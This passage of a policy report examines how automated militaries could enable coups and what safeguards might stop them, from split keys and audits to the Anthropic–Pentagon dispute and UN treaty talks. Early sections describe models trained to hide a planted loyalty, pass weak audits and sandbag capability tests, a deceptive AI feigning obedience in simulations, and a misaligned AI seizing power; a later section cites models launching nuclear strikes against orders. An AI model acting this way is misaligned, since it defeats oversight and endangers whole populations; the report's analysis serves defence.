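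Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to leave fewer competing AI projects, and governments may merge those that remain. They also think a lead could grow quickly once AI does the work of AI researchers. Davidson estimated a 40 percent chance that better software alone would then bring three years' worth of progress in four months. If that happened, a rival four months behind would end up three years' worth of progress behind, but nobody has yet seen progress that fast. Suppliers could refuse to deliver parts, but that would probably come too late to stop a quick coup.

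Testing might expose the plan, which is a serious problem for a company head but hardly matters to a president who acts openly. Davidson suggested that for most of a period of very fast AI progress, a company considering planting a hidden loyalty in its model might conclude that it could get caught. A company with a large lead could reduce this risk by training its model to pass the auditors' tests. It could also tell the model to do badly on tests of its abilities so that outsiders would underestimate them.

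A plotter also can't be sure that the machines will obey him. Filan argued that a company head who gets an AI to hide its loyalty from auditors has good reason to fear that it is hiding something from him too. The heads of AI companies seem to live comfortably, so even a 5 percent chance of losing everything to their own machines should deter them.

Davidson replied that the company could keep its best tests secret from the model and train it to pass only the weaker ones that outsiders use. He also expects planted loyalties to become possible before AI can deceive its developers on its own initiative, because a company could have a million AI systems plan the deception, while a model acting alone would have to improvise. But he accepted part of Filan's argument, that a plotter would want to get his AI into the army faster than his competitors did, and a company that feared misalignment would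 be reluctant to do that.

Plotters with machines have one advantage over those with soldiers: they can rehearse a coup in secret. A general can't ask a battalion whether it would storm parliament without revealing the plan, but a company head could run copies of the control software through thousands of simulated coups. Some doubt would remain, because a deceptive AI might recognise the simulations and pretend to be obedient.

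### If the machines keep the power

A misaligned AI could help a leader seize power and then keep it for itself. A leader would be foolish to give an army to an AI he knew was misaligned, but he might do so if it had convinced him that it was loyal. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup might well succeed for a time. The leader would use the machines to remove the officers, judges and officials who could have opposed him. When the AI stopped taking his orders, those people would no longer be there to help him resist it.

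Alignment research, which tries to make AI do what people intend, would therefore not prevent this kind of coup. Filan pointed out that an army that reliably obeys the president would be successfully aligned. Better alignment would make it more likely that the president, rather than the AI, was in charge after the coup. Davidson added that if everyone knew the alignment problem was solved, the risk of a coup would rise, because leaders would no longer have to fear their own machines.

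## Safeguards in the weapons and the chain of command

Obedient machines give no protection against their own commander, so most proposed safeguards either require several people to agree before the machines act or make the machines refuse certain orders. Armies have decades of experience with the first approach from shared control of nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear keys and codes

Under the American two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. Each person must know the procedure well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a pair of officers in another centre has to do the same before any missile can launch.

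Coded locks guard against someone seizing a weapon and using it. In 1962 the United States began fitting them to its nuclear weapons in Europe, many of which were on allied bases. A locked weapon will not arm without a code that the crew does not have, and later models disable themselves after several wrong codes.

Such locks work only if the organisation that controls them sets them properly. Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer in the 1970s, said that the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

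Neither method restrains the president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone's consent. The officers below him check that the order is genuine, but not whether it is sane. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary in Richard Nixon's last months as president, later said he had told commanders to check any unusual order with him first, though he had no clear legal authority to do so.

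Copying these arrangements would make an automated army fairly safe from a rogue colonel or a thief, but would add no protection against a head of state, who needs fewer accomplices than any other plotter.

### Three signatures out of five

Divided authority means that no person or office can order a force, or release its weapons, alone. A country could apply this to the head of state too by building machines that accept an order only if several officeholders have approved it. For example, releasing the force might require approval from any three of five keyholders: the president, the chief of the general staff, a senior judge and the leaders of the two largest parties in parliament.

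The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key like this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer picks a random curve that starts at 7, say y = 7 + 2x + 3x², and gives each keyholder one point on it. The values at x = 1 to 5 are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. The first three keyholders can find the key by combining their values, which rise by 11 and then by 17. The rise grows by 6 each time, so the one before must have been 5, and the curve starts at 12 − 5 = 7. Two keyholders can't work this out, because curves through their two points can start anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

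When a key is split into shares, whoever combines them holds the whole key and could use it again. Threshold signatures avoid this because each keyholder's device signs the order separately, and any three partial signatures combine into one that the machines accept.

Suppose each keyholder has a 0.1 chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to approve an illegitimate order, and that the five are independent. The chance that at least three are corrupt is

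10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

With a single keyholder the chance is 0.1, so the three-of-five rule is about twelve times safer. But an order the country needs can also fail because keyholders are dead, out of reach or honestly opposed to it. The last column of the table assumes that each keyholder has a 0.1 chance of not signing a lawful order.

| Signatures needed | Enough keyholders are corrupt | Too few sign a lawful order |
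|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If each of five keyholders has a 0.3 chance of refusing a lawful but controversial order, a rule requiring three signatures blocks the order 16 percent of the time. A country might therefore require fewer signatures for shooting down incoming missiles than for moving ground robots into its own capital.

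The low figure of 0.0086 depends on the keyholders being independent. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that one person can control all five approvals. That person might be the keyholders' shared boss, an employee of the company that made all five signing devices, or a hacker who knows a flaw in the software that checks signatures. The chance of failure then rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 0.058. Adding keyholders hardly helps, because a five-of-nine rule cuts the independent part of the risk to about 0.0009 but leaves the total at 0.051.

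A leader who can dismiss keyholders doesn't need to corrupt them, because he can replace any who refuse. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening. Keyholders from different branches of government are harder to replace, since a president can't normally dismiss a judge or an opposition leader.

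An approval is safer if it covers only a particular area, number of machines and period, and if the machines stop when it expires. If three keyholders sign an unrestricted release for an exercise, a general can use it for a coup. Software updates must require the same kind of approval, or a minister could have an engineer install a version that skips the check.

### Caps, suppliers, audits and crews

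Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. That number is hard to estimate, since ten soldiers were enough in Ghana. Suppose a country splits ten million machines equally among 100 commanders. A plotter who needs half a million must recruit five commanders, and anyone he approaches might report him. But this limit would not stop a president who commands all 100, unless they are able and willing to refuse orders.

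They also want governments to buy military AI from several independent providers. If one of four equal suppliers plants a secret loyalty in its systems, only a quarter of the force is affected. That quarter may still be enough for a coup if the other machines don't intervene, and the loyalty could spread further if all four suppliers built their products on the same AI model. Having several suppliers also protects a government more than it restrains it, because the government can replace a supplier that objects.

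Audits for secret loyalties would examine a model, its training data and the code that trained it. Military testing seems to be narrower. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version of Anthropic's Claude before the military uses it. They send it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with a baseline. Tests that relied only on a model's answers failed to detect the secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted.

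*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares inspecting military AI with inspecting nuclear weapons. Inspectors could tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI, and researchers who study the inner workings of models can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even a perfect audit for hidden loyalties would pass a machine that openly obeys the president, because that loyalty isn't hidden.

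Tamper-evident logs record who ordered what. Each entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old order changes every later fingerprint. If a court receives the latest fingerprint each evening, it can detect the change. Logs can't stop a machine, and a plotter who wins may not care what they show. They are more useful before a coup, when they could reveal that a company head has been rehearsing one in simulation. But someone outside the plot must be able to read them. The government version of Claude records risk scores for the prompts it receives, but Anthropic cannot see them.

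A law could also require human crews for one physical step, such as fitting an arming plug to each drone just before launch. At a minute per drone, 100 people would need an hour and forty minutes to arm 10,000 drones. They would know when and where the drones were leaving, and they could refuse to arm them. This requirement would slow launches and put crews within range of enemy fire, so an army at war would press for an exception.

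A human-held shutdown lets somebody outside the chain of command, such as the speaker of parliament, switch the machines off. It would help against hackers as well as coup plotters. However, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping autonomous systems under legal control, points out that military systems may act where communications fail, and faster than a commander can intervene. Designers could instead make the machines stop unless they receive a new signed permit every 24 hours. A jammed machine would then stop by itself, but an enemy could also stop a whole army by jamming it for a day. Coup plotters could also use a shutdown to halt the machines that would have defended the government.

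### Machines that refuse

Designers could give machines something like a soldier's duty to refuse illegal orders, instead of relying on people to withhold their approval. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law, unlike "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their bosses. They think language models can read and reason about laws as people wrote them, so it is no longer necessary to translate a few laws into computer code, as earlier legal scholars imagined. They propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, much as it already does on companies.

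The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 describes how its model Claude should behave, and its standard for seizures of power goes beyond legality. Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable to courts or elections, and whether the attempt relies on secrecy. Claude could therefore refuse to help a president who seizes power through a legal loophole. But the constitution applies to Anthropic's general models, and the company says that some specialised ones don't fully fit it.

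Researchers are also studying refusal in simpler agents. The US Navy's research office helped fund *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), which concerns machines with conflicting obligations. *R-HTN* (2026) describes a planning program that checks whether the current or expected situation violates one of its directives. If it does, the program looks for another way to do what the user wanted. The paper compares this to a guide dog that won't lead its owner into traffic, and to a soldier who refuses to commit crimes against humanity. Looking for another way is useful in traffic but could be dangerous in a coup, because a machine that may not shoot at members of parliament might lock them in instead.

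*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) assumes that the person who gave a command should be able to override a machine's objection to it through a chain of command. This is sensible for a warehouse robot that has misread a safety sensor, but if the person planning a coup holds the override, the machine's refusal only delays him. Somebody else would have to hold the override, perhaps the same three of five keyholders.

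### The case for obedience

Soldiers who depend on a machine need to know that it will act when they call for it. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions based on military doctrine, counts every refusal as a failure. DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused some questions about when a unit may fire, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost none. Those models are old, and the test doesn't measure how they would act in combat, but armies see refusals as a defect. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) aims to remove them.

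The problem is worse when unlawful orders are rare. Suppose an army gives a million orders, of which 100 are unlawful, and its machines refuse 95 percent of the unlawful orders and 1 percent of the lawful ones. They would refuse 95 unlawful orders and about 10,000 lawful ones. More than 99 percent of the refusals would be mistakes, so commanders would soon get used to overriding them. An enemy could cause more mistaken refusals by painting red crosses on its ammunition lorries.

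Machines that can disobey may also take harmful actions against orders. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations by Xu and colleagues in which language models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. It would be safer to let machines disobey only by refusing to act. Anthropic takes this approach in its constitution, where it asks Claude to decline openly and not to sabotage or deceive the people in charge. But even inaction can decide a coup, as when an army stays in its barracks.

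Letting weapons refuse orders also gives power to whoever writes the rules for refusal. *R-HTN* requires only that a program can test whether a situation breaks a directive, and doesn't specify where the directives come from. A ministry that writes them can exempt its minister. If the supplier writes them, an unelected company decides which orders an army will follow. A legislature has a better claim to write them, but it would have to agree on them before a crisis, such as one in which two people each claim to be the lawful president.

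A plotter can also divide an unlawful operation into orders that look lawful. One group of machines closes a bridge, another guards a television station, and a third escorts a minister away, supposedly for the minister's safety. No group has enough information to recognise a coup. This is an argument for narrow rules that a machine can check by itself, for example that no armed robot may enter the government district without parliament's signature. To check this rule, a robot needs only a map and a key to verify the signature. The rule would not protect a television station outside the district, and it would also keep out robots coming to parliament's rescue if the plotters had already captured the people who could sign.

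### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a supplier can limit what an army does with its AI. Claude was not firing weapons autonomously, so the dispute was about future uses. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, always under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

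Anthropic gave its reasons in February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wrote that present AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight, which is lacking, such weapons can't be trusted to show the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. He also argued that surveillance law lags behind the technology. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

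Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, wrote in a memo of 2 March that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also said the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that its leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made the department's case more generally, arguing that commanders can't be sure an essential system will work if its supplier reserves control over its lawful military uses.

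The department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each declaration in a separate court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She cited an email that Michael sent two days after his memo, in which he told Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The evidence also showed that once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down, and the two bans existed only in the contract.

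On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude not to do certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a critical system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

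Some of the majority's evidence was weak. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. The California order describes what seems to be the same incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, not the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. By then the government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

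The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

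Anthropic has therefore been able to withhold its product but not to stop the uses it objected to. Hegseth had told the company in February that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A joint refusal by all the leading companies would have been much harder to get around. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers stayed in the market.

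The case also shows how hard it is for a supplier to have a veto and keep the military's trust. A company that could switch off its models remotely might stop a coup, but Michael called that power an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's defence in California was stronger because the company had no such power. Under the appeals court's reading, refusals that a company trains into its model can also be grounds for exclusion, even if the company means well. Law-following weapons would then depend on the government asking for them.

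### What a leader could remove

Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. The table shows what a head of state would have to do.

| Safeguard | How he could remove it | What might give him away |
|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | Replace them, or install software that skips the check | Dismissals are public, but a software change may not be |
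| Force cap | Put more units under one loyal commander | Other commanders lose their units |
| Several suppliers | Give all new contracts to one | Losing bidders complain |
| Audits | Choose the auditors or classify their findings | The previous auditors may speak out |
| Logs | Stop sending copies outside | The next fingerprint fails to arrive |
| Human crews | Order machines that arm themselves | Factories and mechanics see the new design |
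| Shutdown | Change the code or the receiver | A test of the shutdown fails |
| Refusal rules | Have the supplier retrain the model, or change supplier | The supplier may object in public |
| Contract limits | Demand new terms | The supplier may go to court |

They reply that a leader acting alone can't remove technically enforced terms of service or oversight by other parts of government. The Anthropic dispute weakens the point about terms of service, since a leader who can't change a model can still replace it. They argue more convincingly that many leaders would consider a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity, so a safeguard may work by keeping the opportunity from arising. If a leader has to dismiss a judge, rewrite a contract and retrain a model, each step also warns his opponents.

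Physical locks take longer to remove than software locks. If the signature check is in a chip that takes a mechanic ten minutes to replace, changing it in ten million machines would take 1,000 mechanics about 208 eight-hour days. But a plotter who needs only 10,000 machines could have 100 mechanics finish in just over two working days, and could tell them it was a routine repair.

A leader could also leave the safeguards in existing machines alone and build new ones without them. In an army that replaces a tenth of its machines each year, this would take years to matter. But if the stock doubles every six months, three-quarters of the machines are less than a year old at any time, so machines without the safeguards would outnumber those with them within a year.

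## Treaties, national law and limits on production

A leader who orders new machines without safeguards may still be breaking a law or a treaty that he can't change alone. Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons since 2014, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. They last agreed to ban a new kind of weapon, the blinding laser, in 1995.

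### The Geneva conference of November 2026

A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft the elements of a possible agreement, and adopted them by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened it.

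Supporters of a treaty did better at the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. On 29 October its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The resolution is not binding, and none of the three leading military powers supported it.

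The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, then gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an "instrument", the diplomatic term for any agreed text. Anews reports that the experts will recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop".

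The United States wanted a long process without a commitment to binding rules. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons, and in October it proposed spending five years on a non-binding text. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction in Geneva but thought the Americans had sought a compromise, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays reporting by the Guardian. China commits itself to very little by saying that it favours binding rules once conditions have matured.

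About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations at once. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, also wanted an immediate mandate for a treaty and called the outcome a missed opportunity.

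### What the draft rules would cover

Most of the proposed rules apply the laws of war, or international humanitarian law, to autonomous weapons. These laws protect civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, would bar states from using a weapon whose effects they can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under the draft, states should also restrict an operation's area and duration, the types of target, and the number of attacks the weapons make on their own.

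The draft does not limit how many weapons one person may command. Its closest provision is the limit on attacks, which applies to an operation rather than an army. A commander could allow each of a million drones to make one attack. The draft also calls for a "responsible chain of command and control" and for a human to assess whether the use of the weapons is lawful. A single president commanding through six layers of AI supervisors might claim to meet both conditions.

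In 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. As summarised there, the demand leaves the same gap, because it does not specify how many people must agree to a launch. Requiring human control protects against machines that act on their own, but does not by itself prevent a small group from ruling through machines it controls.

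The December draft did include a clause on production, under which states were to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The clause would have allowed unlimited numbers of lawful weapons, and it did not mention factories that build factories. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, dropped it a day before the group adopted its report. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall", and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that meeting, Austria and Brazil regret the deletion, and Armenia regrets that the text did not address transfers.

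The ICRC has proposed a rule that would do more to prevent a coup. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states in August to ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that target people directly. It warned that once armies have such weapons, police forces may use them too. Because the ban would cover development, a government that complied would have no such weapons to use against its own population. It could still own machines that attack vehicles or block streets, and remotely piloted drones that attack people.

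### Why the laws of war hardly touch a coup

The laws of war apply only in armed conflict. The CCW covers civil wars as well as wars between states, but a 2001 amendment excludes riots and other internal disturbances. If robots disperse unarmed crowds and the army stays in barracks, there is probably no armed conflict, so the treaty's rules would not apply.

The laws of war apply if loyal army units fight back for long enough, but they allow the plotters' machines to attack those units as lawful military targets. Whenever an armed conflict exists, these laws forbid both the plotters and the government to attack civilians, but they don't forbid anyone to seize power.

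A weapons treaty can restrict a government less in policing than in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows the police to use it against rioters. Governments that accept limits on autonomous weapons in war may want a similar exception for their police.

Human rights law applies within a country's own borders. The ICRC points out that this law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, which an autonomous weapon could hardly judge. But a court has to enforce that standard, usually long after the event, and a group that has just seized power can ignore the court or replace its judges.

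### National law

In the United States, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets the rules for approving autonomous weapons. The version issued in January 2023 requires that the weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban them or require a person to approve each attack. Three senior officials must approve most new types before development begins, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

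The reviews cover the type of weapon, not how many the Pentagon buys or who commands them. The directive is also only an internal policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A law passed in 2023 does require the secretary to report any change to the defence committees within 30 days.

Congress has more power through its control of money. The Constitution forbids it to fund the army for more than two years at a time, because the founders feared a standing army under a ruler's control. Congress also sets the number of troops in each service every year, but that limit doesn't cover machines. A president could add a million armed machines without exceeding it, as long as Congress paid for them.

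In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send troops when he considers it impracticable to enforce federal law by ordinary means. In an 1827 case about an earlier law on calling out the militia, the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether such an emergency exists. George H. W. Bush used the Insurrection Act in 1992 to send troops to Los Angeles during the riots there.

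Some of the relevant US laws are worded as if armed forces consist only of people. One makes it a crime for officials to bring "troops or armed men" to a polling place. Another requires the Pentagon to keep members of the armed forces from taking a direct part in searches and arrests. A judge would probably apply both to armed robots. But courts tend to read criminal laws narrowly, so a president's lawyers could argue that the polling-place law doesn't cover robots, and they might need that argument to hold only until polling day was over.

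Courts can restrain a president if his subordinates obey court orders. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let President Trump deploy National Guard troops in Chicago while a lawsuit continued, and about a week later he announced their withdrawal. Officers can cite such a ruling when they refuse an unlawful order. An automated force would comply only if its designers had built it to follow court orders or if the person holding its codes chose to obey.

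Germany's constitution comes closer to divided authority. The government may use the army against organised armed insurgents, but it must stop if either chamber of the legislature demands it. An automated army could enforce this rule directly if its machines shut down when they received a signed order from either chamber. German law requires no such mechanism, so the rule still relies on officers who respect parliament.

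### What inspectors could check

Any limit on numbers or software would need a way to find violations. The table shows how inspectors might check a limit on autonomous drones.

| Step | What inspectors compare | How an owner could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The owner's list of plants, depots and drones with satellite images and purchase records | Leave sites off the list |
| First count | Drones in each depot with the declared number | Keep extra drones elsewhere |
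| Production | Deliveries of motors and explosives with declared output | Claim that missing parts were spares or rejects |
| Software | Programs on a random sample of drones with an approved version | Install an update after the visit |
| Short-notice visits | Suspicious sites with the declaration | Delay the inspectors while lorries leave |

Counting weapons works best when they are large. Under the 1987 treaty that banned medium-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, checking vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile. An attack drone can fit in a backpack, so inspectors at a factory gate would have to search almost everything that left.

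Inspectors could compare a plant's deliveries of parts with its declared output. Suppose a plant declares one million drones in a year and takes in 4.2 million motors. At four motors per drone, 200,000 motors are unaccounted for. They may be spares and rejects, or the owner may have used them to build 50,000 undeclared drones. That number is small compared with a national arsenal but could be more than enough for a coup. Inspectors would therefore be much better at detecting an industry that doubles every six months than at finding the small force that a plotter needs.

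Software is harder to check because a drone that needs a pilot can look the same as one that doesn't. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said in September that the experts' definition depends on what a system is capable of, not on its purpose. Under that definition, a software update could quickly turn a depot of piloted drones into autonomous weapons.

Inspectors could read the software of drones they choose at random. If 5 percent of a large stock carries forbidden software, a sample of 59 drones has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them:

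1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

If only 10,000 drones in ten million carry it, the inspectors need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. At ten minutes per drone, that takes 500 hours. The result holds only for the day of the visit, since the owner can change the software afterwards. Inspectors could seal the update ports, but an army at war needs frequent updates to cope with new kinds of jamming.

Inspectors would also need permission to examine the weapons' software. In September, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. Turkey and other governments have reason to keep these secret, because an enemy who reads a drone's software may learn how to jam or deceive it. Fujimoto and Benz describe confidence-building measures as a more modest first step, in which states exchange information about military AI without agreeing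 to limits. The American delegate in Geneva proposed voluntary exchanges of this kind. They might prevent misunderstandings between armies, but a government that plans to use its machines at home can leave that plan out of the information it shares.

A limit on hardware would last longer than one on software. If a drone has no processor that can recognise targets, no software update can make it hunt people by itself. But civil drones use similar processors to avoid trees and follow their owners, so a general ban would harm a large industry. Inspectors could also test whether authority is divided by choosing a machine at random and checking that it rejects an order with too few signatures. This would catch an owner who had removed the signature check, but not one who kept a secret master key.

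### Export controls and licences

Governments can also restrict the parts that a builder can't make. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and China has required licences to export some drones, engines and thermal cameras since 2023. Shortages among American drone makers show that such controls can slow a build-up, provided the buyer has no other supplier and hasn't already stockpiled the parts.

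Chip controls would limit a drone army less than its size suggests, because the strictest controls cover data-centre processors, while a small drone can find a target with a chip like the one in a phone. The controls are more likely to affect the training of the drones' software and the large AI models that supervise a swarm. Small chips are also easy to smuggle or resell. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia computing module in Russia's V2U attack drone, despite American sanctions.

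The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civil and military uses, has the same weakness as the CCW. It works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block new controls.

Export controls don't restrain the government that imposes them. China could stop exporting motors and keep using them in its own drones, so a Chinese leader planning to use an automated army at home would face no shortage. A company or rebel group is easier to stop because it has to buy its supplies from somebody. Explosives may be the best item to license for such buyers, since civil drones don't need them. Mines and quarries use large amounts, but an AI company would have trouble justifying an order for a tonne.

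Licences could also cover the factories. A government might require approval before an automated plant builds a second plant, or require an outside inspector to hold part of the key that lets the plant's robots make new designs. Such rules would directly address replication. They would also give whoever issues the licences power over a growing industry, so a legislature would need to make sure that a president could not exempt his own projects.

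### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that Drexler helped to found, wrote the best-known rules for self-replicating machines. The rules came out of a 1999 workshop on molecular nanotechnology, and the institute has revised them several times. The central rule is that developers should not build machines that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

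The guidelines recommend several ways to design for this. A replicator could depend on an artificial fuel or on "vitamins" that do not exist in nature, so that it stops copying itself when it leaves the factory. It could receive its building instructions by broadcast instead of carrying a full set, which would remove the tape from von Neumann's machine. Developers could also give it an expiry date and make each copy traceable.

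The same precautions would suit a drone factory, which could be designed to require a signed instruction for every batch or a special part that only one supplier makes. They would prevent runaway copying but not control by a small group. Whoever runs the transmitter can stop a replicator that needs a broadcast to keep working, as can whoever owns the supply of a rare part it needs. If one leader controls both, the safeguards against gray goo also secure his control of the arsenal. Dividing control of the instructions and the parts between separate institutions would reduce this danger.

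The guidelines are voluntary. Commercial developers have good reason to follow them, since a factory that copies itself without permission is of little use to its owner. But a government that wanted a self-sufficient weapon would have a reason to break them, because a machine that needs no outside supplies is harder for an enemy to stop.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Two existing treaties show how much difference inspectors make. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. Members declare their stocks and production plants, and inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed and visit civilian chemical plants. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes. Russia and the United States both finished after the 2012 deadline.

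The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection body. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. States later spent years negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001 because it thought inspections would fail to catch violators and would expose commercial secrets.

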